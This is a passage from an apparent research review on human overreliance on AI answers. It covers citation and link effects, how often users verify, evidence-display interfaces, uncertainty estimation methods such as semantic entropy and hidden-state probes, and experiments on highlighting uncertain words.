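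Ding and colleagues measured only trust and did not record which answers were wrong, so their experiment cannot show that anyone accepted an error because of a citation. Neither can *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), a larger preregistered experiment on a representative US sample. It does provide firmer evidence for the badge effect on trust, since links and citations raised trust in AI search even when they were incorrect or invented.

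### What people prefer when they compare answers

In *Search Arena* (2025), people compared answers from AI systems that can search the web and voted for the one they preferred. Answers with more citations tended to win. In a statistical model of the votes, supporting citations had a weight of 0.29 and irrelevant ones had a weight of 0.27, so people rewarded the two almost equally. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

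In later studies, readers judged citations more critically. *SciArena* (2025) collected votes on answers about scientific literature. Its users gave much less weight to the number of citations and clearly preferred answers whose citations were relevant and correctly attached to the text. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) analysed votes from SciArena and ResearchQA, another collection of research questions. In both, people preferred fewer citations from a wider range of sources. In ResearchQA, they also penalised answers whose in-text citations did not match the reference list.

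Differences in the kind of question asked probably explain much of this disagreement. People who ask about scientific literature often want the references themselves, and may know enough to recognise a bad one. They can also spot a mismatch between the text and the reference list without opening any of the sources. So these results show that some readers look closely at citations, but not that they read the sources. A vote for the better of two answers also doesn't show whether the voter would have rejected a wrong answer seen alone.

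Kim and colleagues' experiment also shows signs of the badge effect. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, sources raised people's average confidence in their final answer from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7, although only 31.8% of those answers were correct. Several participants wrote that sources made an answer more credible, and 29 said they had gone against Theta when it gave no sources. Links also led people to accept fewer errors despite their higher confidence, which is possible because a minority opened pages that could prove Theta wrong. Random links would still reassure people without helping them correct errors.

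### How often people check in ordinary use

Participants in experiments are paid to attend to an answer and its links. Pew Research Center instead used browsing records to study how US adults search Google when nobody has asked them to evaluate anything. According to The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link*, the records covered 900 people and nearly 69,000 searches in March 2025. When Google showed an AI summary, people clicked a source inside it in about 1% of visits. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits with a summary and 15% of visits without one.

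A low click rate doesn't by itself show overreliance, because many searches are for things like a shop's opening hours, and a person who gets a correct summary loses nothing by not opening the source. But if only one visit in a hundred leads to a source, readers can catch very few of the errors by checking sources.

The 12 students in Ouyang and Narechania's study had more reason to check, because their task was to judge whether answers from nine chatbots were accurate. Nobody mentioned the references to them. Hover and click rates were highest for ChatGPT, at about 22% and 12%. Most satisfaction ratings were above 4 out of 5, including for chatbots with poor references. The sample is tiny and the systems date from July 2025, so the ranking of chatbots means little, but the low rates fit the other evidence.

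People describe themselves as more careful than the click rates suggest. Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 US adults who used AI at least monthly, and 94.7% said they verified answers some of the time, while 39 people said they never did and 14 said they always did. The most common methods were searching the web and reviewing the sources the AI gave. A person who checks one answer in fifty can truthfully claim to check sometimes, so these answers may be consistent with the click rates. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, 42% of the people who saw citations hovered over at least one, but they did so on only 9.8% of answers.

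### Questions and objections in real conversations

Readers can also question an answer by replying to it, which is simpler than clicking a source and isn't recorded in click data. Biswas and Lin studied such replies in two collections of real chats. ShareChat contains conversations that users of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity shared publicly between 2023 and 2025. WildChat contains ChatGPT conversations from people who had agreed to share them for research.

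The researchers paired each answer with the user's next message, which gave 489,283 pairs from 98,007 conversations. A language model then sorted the replies into four groups:

- **Checking** means asking for evidence, grounds or confirmation, as in "What is your source?"
- **Challenging** means disputing the answer or proposing a correction.
- **Accepting** means carrying on without visible doubt.
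- **Not qualifying** covers everything else, such as replies to answers that contained no checkable claim.

About three-quarters of the pairs qualified. Users checked or challenged the answer in 30.3% of the qualifying ShareChat pairs and 25.2% of those from WildChat, or 28.7% overall. One person reviewed 200 replies that the model had labelled as checking and 200 labelled as challenging, and agreed with 89% and 92% of the labels respectively. Nobody measured how many checks and challenges the model missed, so the true rate could be higher.

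This rate is far higher than the click rates, but it measures how often people object, which takes a few words. A programmer whose code has just failed may object without consulting any source.

Biswas and Lin found that users questioned answers with links more often than other answers, whereas they should do so less often if links only reassured people. Relative to accepting an answer, checking it was 1.73 times as likely when it contained a web address as when it didn't, and challenging it was 1.86 times as likely, after controlling for the platform, the answer's length and the conversation's opening topic. But this doesn't show that links make people sceptical. An answer may contain a link because the user had already asked for a source, and that user may well ask again.

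Answers that merely invoked research or experts were also followed by slightly more questioning (1.18 times for checking and 1.07 times for challenging). The program detected such answers 32% of the time, but this is probably too high, because a small manual check found that only about two-thirds of the detected cases were genuine. That would put the share nearer 21%, which is still about 16 such answers for every one with a web address.

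Users questioned answers mostly in a minority of conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five qualifying replies, users questioned more than 70% of answers. Conversations that began with a technical problem or a search for information were more than twice as likely to be in this group as those that began with a writing task. Similarly, in Kim and colleagues' experiment, a few people opened links every time and most never did. The average rate of checking therefore describes few users, and better links may mostly benefit people who already check.

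### Putting the evidence beside the claim

Checking sources takes time. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people who opened a link spent an average of 2.11 minutes on the question, compared with 1.08 minutes for those who didn't. When the AI is accurate, people who spend this extra time usually find no error.

Showing the relevant passage next to a claim can reduce the work of checking it. The people Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred quoted excerpts to bare links for this reason. One said she would probably skip the sources when in a rush because checking them was extra work. The interviewees also wanted to see which part of the answer each source supported, and preferred text that unfolds in place to a pop-up window.

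Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026), in *PaperTrail*, took this idea further with a system for questions about scientific papers. It works in three stages:

1. Before anyone asks a question, a language model divides each paper into separate factual claims. The program finds sentences in the paper that resemble each claim and stores them as its evidence.
2. When a user asks a question, one model writes an answer, and a second model divides the answer into claims.
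3. The program selects the paper claims that are relevant to the question, and a model matches them with claims in the answer that mean the same thing.

The user sees the answer with its claims highlighted. Clicking on a claim shows the matching claim from the paper and its evidence. Relevant claims that the answer left out appear on red cards, and a bar shows the share of relevant claims that the answer included. The system can therefore reveal omissions, which an ordinary citation cannot. However, errors made by the model that extracts the claims also affect what the user sees. In a test on biomedical abstracts, the extraction step recovered 88% of the claims that people had marked. It recovered only 62% on another dataset, whose reference claims came from a language model.

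Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested PaperTrail with 26 NASA scientists and engineers. Each participant edited two LLM-written drafts of about 300 words, one summarising four papers on Mars missions and the other defending one of the papers against likely criticism. They used PaperTrail for one draft and a simpler interface for the other. The simpler interface already showed the source text when a user clicked on a sentence in an answer, so the experiment compared two ways of displaying evidence. It did not test whether quoted passages work better than bare links.

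PaperTrail lowered average trust in the LLM from 4.22 to 3.68 out of 7, a statistically significant drop. But people didn't edit the drafts more. To measure reliance, the researchers counted the fewest word changes that would turn the original draft into the participant's final version, leaving out common words such as "the":

**Reliance** = 1 − (word changes ÷ number of words in the longer version)

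A score of 1 means that the participant changed nothing. The average was 0.73 with the simpler interface and 0.75 with PaperTrail, a difference that chance could easily explain. Confidence in the finished text was also similar (4.27 and 4.05 out of 7).

This measure is a poor indicator of whether people rejected errors. Suppose a draft has 150 words that count and one of them is a false figure. A participant who finds and corrects the figure scores 0.993, almost the same as one who changes nothing. Another who rewrites half the draft for style but leaves the false figure scores about 0.5, and so appears less overreliant on the LLM. The result shows that lower trust did not lead to more rewriting, but not whether PaperTrail helped people find the mistakes that mattered.

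The study conditions also made careful checking harder. Participants had about 20 minutes per draft and waited around 90 seconds for an answer to a new question, although answers to prepared questions appeared instantly. They rated PaperTrail as less usable than the simpler interface (4.48 against 5.05), and one complained of a cluttered display on a small laptop screen. Another wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". Martin-Boyle and colleagues excluded 12 of the 38 people who took part, mostly for rushing, entering gibberish or giving up because of delays. With 26 people left, the study could easily have missed a modest change in behaviour.

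*Attribution Gradients* (2025) tested a similar design with a more informative measure. Its interface lets readers divide a sentence of an AI answer into claims and see excerpts of evidence for each one, with a count of each type of excerpt. Clicking an excerpt opens it in the source, with notes on how its context relates to the claim. Afterwards, participants rewrote a claim from memory to reflect the evidence they had seen. Graders judged the rewritten claims better in almost every respect when participants had used this interface, although the increase in the amount of evidence included was not statistically significant.

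Unlike the edit counts in PaperTrail, these grades measure whether people changed a claim in the right direction. However, the participants knew their task was to examine the evidence. The improvement shows that people learn more from well-arranged evidence once they look at it, but the browsing records suggest that most people would not look at it.

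## How systems estimate which passages may be wrong

Few readers check more than a handful of the claims in an answer, so uncertainty highlighting should point them to the passages most likely to be wrong. To do this, a system has to score each passage without access to the correct answer. It can use the probabilities the model assigned to its own tokens, compare several answers to the same question, prompt the model to rate its confidence, or run a detector trained to recognise errors.

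### Token probabilities and entropy

A model computes token probabilities in order to write, so this signal costs almost nothing. If the chosen token had a generation probability of *p*, its uncertainty is 1 − *p*. "Tallinn" at 0.92 scores 0.08. Perplexity, another common measure, is 1/*p*. Entropy takes into account all the tokens that the model could have written next, not only the one it chose:

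**Entropy** = −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and it rises as the probability spreads out. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69 nats, and four give 1.39.

A passage's joint probability shrinks with every token, so a long true sentence can look less certain than a short false one. Systems usually correct for length by averaging the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of adding them. For tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, converting the average back to a probability gives 0.71 per token. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) note in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* that this correction has had some success in practice but has little theoretical justification.

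The main weakness of these scores is that they mix uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about wording. Suppose a model writing about a lighthouse gives "about", "roughly", "around" and "approximately" a probability of 0.25 each before "30 metres tall". Whichever word it picks will have an uncertainty of 0.75, although all four sentences are true. The model then gives a false opening date a probability of 0.97, because many web pages repeat the mistake. A highlighter using these scores would mark the chosen word but not the false date.

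Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests after it has learned to predict text, can make token probabilities less informative about whether an answer is right. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, gave multiple-choice questions to open models from five developers, before and after this tuning. Many of the tuned models, though not Mistral's, put nearly all the probability on one option for every question, so those probabilities hardly varied between right and wrong answers.

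Among models that write working notes before answering, OpenAI's gpt-oss settled on one option early in its notes, and its probabilities collapsed in the same way. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 weighed several options and kept more informative probabilities, but their notes were much longer.

Developers can use a model's token probabilities only if the company running the model reveals them. OpenAI did not provide GPT-4's when Farquhar and colleagues ran their experiments, but did by the time they published.

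### AUROC and calibration

Researchers usually judge an uncertainty score by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong claim scores higher than a randomly chosen right one. Suppose two wrong claims score 0.8 and 0.3, and three right claims score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The wrong claim scores higher in five of the six pairs of a wrong and a right claim, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect ones give 1.

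AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, while calibration depends on their values. If a model is well calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Researchers often measure this with the expected calibration error. They group answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each gap by the number of answers in its group. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 48 right (80%), and gives 40 answers with 60% confidence and gets 24 right (60%). The gaps are 10 percentage points and zero, so the expected calibration error is 6 points.

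A score can do well on calibration and badly on AUROC, or the reverse. A model that is right 80% of the time and attaches "80%" to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5, so its scores can't help anyone find an error. Müller and colleagues warn that collapsed probabilities can look well calibrated for this reason. A method that gives every wrong claim an error score of 0.02 and every right one 0.01 has an AUROC of 1, although its scores are useless as probabilities. Highlighting depends mainly on how the scores rank claims. Calibration matters when a developer wants a mark to mean the same thing in every answer, such as "at least a 30% chance of error".

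### Agreement among repeated answers

Since the choice of each token is partly random, a model can answer the same question differently each time. If it gives a different date on every attempt, any one of those dates is probably a guess. Farquhar and colleagues turned this idea into a score called semantic entropy, which they compute as follows:

1. Ask the model the same question several times. They used ten answers.
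2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which another language model decides.
3. Estimate the probability of each meaning. The full method adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group. A simpler "discrete" version uses the group's share of the answers.
4. Compute the entropy of the meanings, using the same formula as for tokens.

Suppose ten answers about a museum's opening fall into three groups: seven give 1931, two give 1913 and one gives 1930. The discrete version gives

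−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats.

The entropy would be zero if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if each gave a different date. Grouping by meaning is essential because, if every answer were worded differently, counting exact wordings would also give 2.30, even though seven answers contain the same date.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets, using open models such as LLaMA 2. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning. The discrete version did about as well and needs only the text of the answers, so it works even when a company doesn't share its model's probabilities.

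A program that groups answers by meaning can make mistakes. When asked about the launch of a television service, LLaMA 2 sometimes gave the full date and sometimes only the year. The program treated these as different meanings and flagged a correct answer as possibly wrong.

Long texts are even harder to check, because a second biography of the same person may cover different events without contradicting the first. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split each biography into separate claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and collected three new answers to each question. This method takes a lot of computation. Even a one-sentence answer requires ten extra answers and comparisons between them, and every claim in a long text needs its own answers and comparisons.

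Agreement between answers can be an unusually well-calibrated measure. Müller and colleagues compared four methods on 685,000 responses to science and mathematics questions, and only the share of answers that agreed with each other closely matched how often the answers were correct. This may not hold for every model. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that base models were well calibrated in this sense when they answered immediately, but that instruction tuning and step-by-step reasoning could each break the match. A developer would therefore need to test calibration on the model in question.

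The method can't detect an error that the model repeats every time. If all ten answers contain the same popular misconception, the semantic entropy is zero. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *SPANUQ*, collected data that show how common such errors are. They divided answers by the model Qwen3-14B into claims and generated 20 more answers to each question. Claude Opus 4.6 then judged whether each new answer supported the claim, contradicted it or did not mention it. The claim's score was

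**Contradiction rate** = contradicting answers ÷ (contradicting + supporting answers)

With 12 contradicting answers, three supporting ones and five that don't mention the claim, the rate is 12/15, or 0.8.

Five people then checked 2,000 of the claims against outside sources. Among the 291 claims with a rate of 0.5 or more, 77.7% were wrong. Among the other 1,709, 8.6% were wrong. Because the second group is much larger, a system that marked only claims with a rate of at least 0.5 would have missed about 147 of the 373 errors (39%), even after generating 20 extra answers to each question.

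Marks on correct claims mostly reflected real disagreement among the model's answers. Zhang and colleagues examined 45 correct claims with high rates and found that the 20 answers conflicted in 40 cases. In those cases, the model's first answer was right, but its other answers varied.

### Asking the model how confident it is

The simplest question to ask the model is "How confident are you, from 0 to 100?" In a variant called P(True), the model reads its own answer and labels it "True" or "False", and the score is the probability that the model generates "True". Both methods take one short extra request, and any chatbot can state a number.

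These scores tend to be high whatever the answer. Müller and colleagues found that models used only a few different numbers, mostly high ones, and that for instruction-tuned models the numbers were unrelated to accuracy. The gpt-oss models did somewhat better on hard questions. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-14B judged 93.8% of claims to be true. P(True) had an AUROC of 0.53 and stated confidence 0.59, little better than chance. The comparison puts stated confidence at a disadvantage because the model gave one number for the whole answer, which can't separate the answer's true claims from its false ones.

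Stronger models often do better. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compares models by Brier score, the average squared difference between stated confidence (from 0 to 1) and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Lower is better, and always stating 50% would score 0.25. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, and GPT-5 scored 0.117 at its standard reasoning setting. But Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model from the same generation as the Pro, scored 0.367, which is worse than older Gemini models and always stating 50%.

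*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) shows that models can state the same confidence but differ in accuracy. On a 34-question quiz about charts, GPT-5.6-sol stated an average confidence of 97.9 and got 97.1% right. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated almost the same confidence, 97.8, but got only 84.3% right, making about five times as many errors. Claude Fable 5 was underconfident, with an average confidence of 89.3 and an accuracy of 97.1%.

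Even if a model's average confidence matches its accuracy, its confidence helps a reader find errors only when it is lower on wrong answers. Sánchez also tested models on a harder task, combining facts from a folder of financial documents, and reports that they were as confident when wrong as when right.

### Detectors that learn from labelled errors

A detector can also learn what errors look like from text in which somebody has already marked them. Some detectors read the model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers that a model computes for each token on the way to its next prediction. A linear probe is the simplest kind:

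**Score** = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Here *h* is the token's hidden state, *w* is a list of weights learned from labelled examples, and *b* is a constant. The probe multiplies each number in *h* by its weight and adds up the results and *b*, and the function σ converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. This takes very little computation, and the probe can run while the model writes.

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to find invented names, dates, citations and similar details. They had models write long, detailed answers, and Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web for each detail and labelled it as supported or not. A phrase such as "born in 2002" may be wrong only in its last digits, so the training came to require a high score on at least one token of a false phrase rather than all of them. In tests, they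 gave each detail the score of its highest-scoring token.

Their results for Llama 3.3 70B include a stronger probe that also makes small changes to the model's weights. The middle column gives the share of unsupported details each method found when it wrongly flagged 10% of the supported ones.

| Method | AUROC, long answers | Found at 10% false alarms, long answers | AUROC, short trivia answers |
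|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 30% | 0.81 |
| Token entropy | 0.71 | 30% | 0.84 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% | 0.81 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 65% | 0.95 |
| Probe with changes to the model | 0.90 | 72% | 0.98 |

Token scores did much better on trivia, probably because a short answer leaves little room for alternative wordings. With the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, plain entropy even beat the linear probe on trivia (0.94 against 0.92). The probes did far better than token scores on long answers, which readers most need help with.

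The labels behind these figures are imperfect. A person who checked 50 of them agreed with 84%. When Obeso and colleagues planted known errors in Wikipedia passages, the labelling procedure caught 80.6% of them but also flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details. The probes also target single details, so they may miss a false connection between two real people. The researchers also tried stopping the model whenever a token's score passed a threshold, but reducing errors meaningfully this way lost about half of the correct answers.

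Zhang and colleagues trained their detector, SpanUQ, on the contradiction rates described above, without any web search. It uses the hidden states of a single answer to divide the answer into spans that each carry one piece of information, and to predict how often 20 further answers would contradict each span. The further answers are needed only for training. For each model, preparing the training data took about 40 hours of processor time and $1,000 in labelling fees, and training then took three to nine hours. In use, the detector adds less than 3% to the time the model takes to write.

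On held-out answers by Qwen3-14B to 2,000 prompts, SpanUQ had an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.603 for token entropy and 0.808 for SelfCheckGPT, which compares ten sampled answers. But the test labels came from the same procedure as the training labels, so this result measures how well SpanUQ predicts disagreement between answers, not how well it finds false claims.

The gap is smaller when people judge which claims are false. In the human-checked sample, 18.6% of claims were false. If a system marked the 20% of claims that SpanUQ scored as most uncertain, 10.5% of the remaining claims would be false, compared with 15.2% if it used token entropy. Out of 100 claims, marking 20 would catch about 10 of the 19 errors with SpanUQ, about six with token entropy and about four at random. Even SpanUQ would leave nearly half of the errors unmarked.

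SpanUQ and the linear probes read hidden states, so an outside developer can't attach them to a model whose owner keeps those states private. A detector that reads only the finished text avoids this problem. Obeso and colleagues found that a probe on one model could check another model's text with little loss of accuracy, if the first model read that text. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) trained separate small models, called TokenHD, to check finished text.

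TokenHD looks for mistakes in reasoning, where a web search is little help. Four language models marked the errors in GPT-4o-mini's solutions to mathematics problems, and Min and colleagues combined their marks, giving the more reliable models more weight. They trained TokenHD on about 49,000 solutions. Two stronger models, GPT-5 and o3, marked the errors in the test sets.

On incorrect solutions to one set of 500 problems, the largest detector had an F1 score of 64.6 out of 100 for identifying incorrect tokens. The same model scored 49.5 before this training, and o4-mini, the best of the four models that supplied training labels, scored 71.4. On correct solutions, the detector left 98.7% of tokens unmarked. Min and colleagues compared TokenHD with other error-detection models but not with token probabilities, which take less computation, so their results don't show how much TokenHD would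 add to those probabilities.

TokenHD did much worse on unfamiliar text. Its score fell to 41.4 on mathematics answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash, 49.4 on GPT-4o-mini's answers to one set of programming problems, and 22.4 on Gemini's answers to the same problems. Training on a broader mix of data raised the two programming scores to 73.6 and 68.2 but hardly changed the score for Gemini's mathematics. A developer who switches to a new model or subject may therefore have to retrain the detector.

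Finding an error is also easier than fixing it. Min and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini up to three attempts to correct its own wrong solutions. It succeeded 16.9% of the time when it was told only that the answer was wrong, 19.9% with TokenHD's marks, and 20.3% with marks on the errors GPT-5 and o3 identified.

### From scores to marks

Readers see words, so a system with token scores has to combine them. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, used GPT-4o-mini's token probabilities to color words by uncertainty. Their program drops punctuation, averages the logarithms of the probabilities of the tokens within each word, and computes

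**Word uncertainty** = 1 − exp(average log probability)

Suppose a surname consists of three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. The formula gives the name a score of 0.45. If the program instead used the maximum, the score of the most uncertain token, as Obeso and colleagues did with their probe scores, the name would score 0.8. With a threshold of 0.5, only the maximum would mark the name. The maximum is better at catching a single wrong digit in a date, but it also marks more long phrases, since each extra token adds a chance of a high score.

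A system that flags units larger than a token must also decide where each one starts and ends. TokenHD marks every token that scores above 0.5 and joins neighbouring marked tokens into a passage. Marking whole sentences is simpler, but a sentence may contain three correct claims and one wrong one, and the reader then has to find the wrong one. SpanUQ learns where each claim begins and ends, and its spans matched the reference spans much better than fixed 20-token blocks did (F1 of 0.91 against 0.65).

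A lower threshold marks more passages, so it catches more errors but also marks more correct text. Zhang and colleagues suggest about 0.3 for medical or legal review, where a missed error has serious consequences, 0.5 for customer service and 0.7 for creative writing. Villavicencio and colleagues let readers adjust the threshold.

### Which readers gain from the marks

Suppose a report contains 100 claims, 10 of them wrong. A detector marks 20 claims, including seven of the errors, so 13 marks are false alarms and three errors are unmarked. This hypothetical detector performs about as well as Obeso and colleagues' best probes. Assume that checking a claim always reveals whether it is wrong, and that readers who see the marks check only the marked claims.

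| What the reader would do without marks | Checks without marks | Errors missed without marks | Checks with marks | Errors missed with marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | 0 | 10 | 20 | 3 |
| Check a random half | 50 | 5 on average | 20 | 3 |
| Check everything | 100 | 0 | 20 | 3 |

The marks help readers who would have checked none of the claims or only half of them. Those who would have checked half find two more errors on average with 30 fewer checks. Readers who would have checked every claim save 80 checks but miss three errors. The break-even point is the share of errors the detector catches, here 70%, so anyone who would have checked more than 70 random claims misses more errors by relying on the marks.

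Marking claims does harm when readers skip the unmarked ones. A reader with time for 50 checks could check the 20 marked claims first and then 30 of the 80 unmarked ones. Those 30 would contain about one of the three remaining errors, so the reader would miss about two, compared with five when checking at random. But readers can easily assume that an unmarked passage has passed a test. Zhang and colleagues warn designers against giving this impression, since their scores are lowest on errors that the model repeats consistently.

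Marks also become less informative as models improve. In the example, 7 of the 20 marks are on real errors, about one in three. If only one claim in 100 were wrong and the detector's catch rate and false alarm rate stayed the same, it would mark about 15 claims per report, and only about one mark in 21 would be on an error. A developer could raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but the detector would then miss more of the few remaining errors.

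## What highlighting uncertain passages does to readers

Experiments on uncertainty highlighting have produced conflicting results. In one, red marks doubled the share of people who avoided a model's error. In others, marks made people either less willing or more willing to follow advice, whether it was good or bad. The experiments differed in how well the marks matched the errors and in what readers could do about a marked passage.

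### Red numbers in a car-buying task

The strongest result in favour of highlighting comes from two experiments in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025). The experiments were run in 2023 with GPT-3.5 and GPT-3, which are far weaker than current models. Participants imagined running a delivery service and chose between pairs of SUVs. The better vehicle in each pair was the one with more cargo space for its length, so every choice had a right answer.

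The first experiment measured overreliance without any highlighting. Ninety people made five choices using either an ordinary search engine or a search tool built on GPT-3.5. On the first four choices, where the model's figures were mostly right, accuracy was similar (92% with ordinary search and 95% with the LLM), and people with the LLM took about half as long. For the fifth choice, the researchers picked the 2020 Toyota 4Runner because GPT-3.5 often gave its cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down. Accuracy on this choice was 93% with ordinary search and 47% with the LLM.

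Of the 51 people using the LLM, 27 got a wrong answer about the fifth pair, and all 27 chose the wrong vehicle. The other 24 got the right answer and chose correctly. Most people who asked one question and got a wrong answer had pasted in the whole task, while the 11 people who asked four or more questions all got accurate figures. Participants rated the LLM's results just as reliable as the search engine's, which suggests that they didn't notice the errors.

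In the second experiment, 120 other people made three choices with a tool built on GPT-3, whose token probabilities were available, unlike those of GPT-3.5. One group saw plain text. A second saw measurements in red if the model had assigned the number a probability of 50% or less. A third saw the same red marks, plus green marks on all other measurements. The third choice was again one the model tended to get wrong, and 26% of people got it right without marks, 53% with red marks and 58% with red and green marks. Each group had about 40 people, so the difference between the two kinds of marking is about two people.

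The marks worked by prompting people to ask follow-up questions. Among participants who began with a single question comparing the two vehicles, only 2 of the 19 in the unmarked group asked a useful follow-up question on either of the last two choices. In the marked groups, 5 of 24 did so on the second choice, where the model's figures were right, and 15 of 31 did so on the third, where they were often wrong. Most of the extra checks came where people needed them, although about half of the 31 still made the third choice without a useful follow-up. Behaviour again changed much more than opinion, as average ratings of the tool's reliability hardly changed (4.1 out of 5 without marks, 3.8 with red and 4.0 with both colours).

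However, the set-up made the highlights unusually informative. The researchers gave GPT-3 the true measurements in a hidden instruction for every query except the first one about the third pair. For the earlier pairs, the model could copy the figures and gave them high probabilities. For the first query about the third pair, it had to rely on what it had learned in training, and its mistakes tended to have low probabilities. Anyone who asked about that pair again got the true figures. Outside the laboratory, a model's mistakes may have high probabilities, and asking again may only repeat them.

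The experiment also provides little evidence about how much harm false alarms do, meaning red marks on correct figures. Accuracy on the first two choices was high in all three groups, but few correct figures had red marks, so readers had little reason to doubt them.

### Marks compared with disclaimers and withheld answers

Bo and colleagues tested highlighting alongside two simpler aids, with 400 participants and advice written by GPT-4o. There were two tasks. One used difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools, each with five options. In the other, people estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in a photographed jar. The experiment used the two-stage design, with good or bad advice chosen at random. Each person was in one of four groups:

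- **Advice only:** GPT-4o recommended an answer and gave a short explanation.
- **Disclaimer:** The same advice ended with a reminder to verify the information.
- **Highlighting:** Words with a generation probability below about 37% appeared in red, and those below about 61% in pink.
- **Answer withheld:** The advice supported an answer without stating it, or left out the last step of the calculation.

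The table uses the two-stage measures defined earlier. In the jar task, a person counted as relying on the advice if they moved more than halfway towards it. Someone who first guessed 300, saw advice of 500 and settled on 420 had moved 60% of the way.

| | Advice only | Disclaimer | Highlighting | Answer withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic: RAIR | 66% | 71% | 52% | 58% |
| Logic: RSR | 44% | 56% | 62% | 63% |
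| Logic: RAIR ÷ (1 − RSR) | 1.17 | 1.62 | 1.35 | 1.54 |
| Jars: RAIR | 80% | 74% | 80% | 45% |
| Jars: RSR | 39% | 47% | 42% | 55% |
| Jars: RAIR ÷ (1 − RSR) | 1.32 | 1.38 | 1.37 | 1.01 |

On the logic questions, highlighting helped people resist bad advice, raising RSR from 44% to 62%. But people also followed good advice less often. RAIR fell from 66% to 52%, though this could be due to chance, as could the small improvement in the ratio. In the jar task, highlighting changed little by this measure. When Bo and colleagues counted only people who adopted the advice almost completely, highlighting reduced the use of good advice from 47% to 30%. People still moved towards a highlighted estimate but stopped short of accepting it.

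Bo and colleagues conclude that all three aids reduced overreliance in at least some conditions but generally did not improve appropriate reliance, and that highlighting affected reliance the least. This last conclusion fits the jar task better than the logic questions, where highlighting changed both rates more than the disclaimer did.

The disclaimer was the only aid that significantly improved the ratio, and only on the logic questions. This is surprising because the same sentence appeared under every piece of advice, so it could not show which advice was wrong. Bo and colleagues suggest that it slowed people just enough to interrupt their habit of accepting advice. They also warn that people may learn to ignore a disclaimer they see every day. The improvement could instead be due to chance, since its p-value was 0.04 and it was one of 36 comparisons, with no correction for multiple tests.

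Withholding the answer raised RSR on both tasks but also slowed people down. In the jar task, it made them much less likely to use good advice, perhaps because they did not think the remaining arithmetic was worth the effort.

None of the aids significantly changed the accuracy of people's final answers. Part of the reason is that participants' first answers to the logic questions were right only 36% of the time, so many who ignored wrong advice kept a different wrong answer. Bo and colleagues still counted these people when they calculated RSR, which includes everyone who ignored wrong advice.

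People who saw highlighted advice rated it as less accurate and less helpful than people who saw plain advice did. On the logic questions, the highlight group's confidence also rose more after a wrong decision about whether to rely on the advice than after a right one. The highlights therefore did not give people a better sense of when the advice was wrong.

Two features of the experiment limited how much the highlighting could help. Participants could not consult anything outside the survey, so if a red word made them doubt the advice, they could not check it. The researchers also assigned which answer the advice recommended. A model can argue for an assigned answer in ordinary, highly probable words, so low token probabilities would not necessarily show where the argument went wrong.

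### Marks on words and on reasoning steps

Villavicencio and colleagues had 192 participants answer eight hard yes-or-no medical questions with the help of GPT-4o-mini, which was right on four and wrong on four. Participants could check its answers by opening the links in them or using a Google search panel on the same page. The researchers required participants to have at least an undergraduate degree and excluded people with medical jobs.

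One group saw the answers without any uncertainty information. Another saw words shaded in red according to their token probabilities. A third saw a diagram of the answer's central claim and the arguments for and against it, with an uncertainty score for each part that the model had supplied itself. A fourth group saw one score for the whole answer. These are the averages for the first three groups, as estimated by the researchers' statistical model:

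| | No uncertainty shown | Marks on words | Diagram of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate, all answers | 67.4% | 73.0% | 66.9% |
| Agreement rate, AI right | 82.7% | 88.6% | 82.0% |
| Agreement rate, AI wrong | 51.7% | 57.3% | 51.9% |
| Final answers correct | 65.7% | 64.8% | 64.6% |

Highlighting words to show readers where to be careful made them agree with the AI more often, by about six percentage points, whether it was right or wrong. Explanations had a similar effect in Kim and colleagues' experiment on source links.

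Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that marks on words reassure readers about the rest of the text. An overconfident model will produce few dark red words even in a wrong answer, so the answer may look mostly sound. The researchers deliberately did not pick answers whose marks matched the errors, because they wanted to test the kind of signal current models provide. Some participants used the marks to decide what to check, while others found them distracting, and one called them "visual noise".

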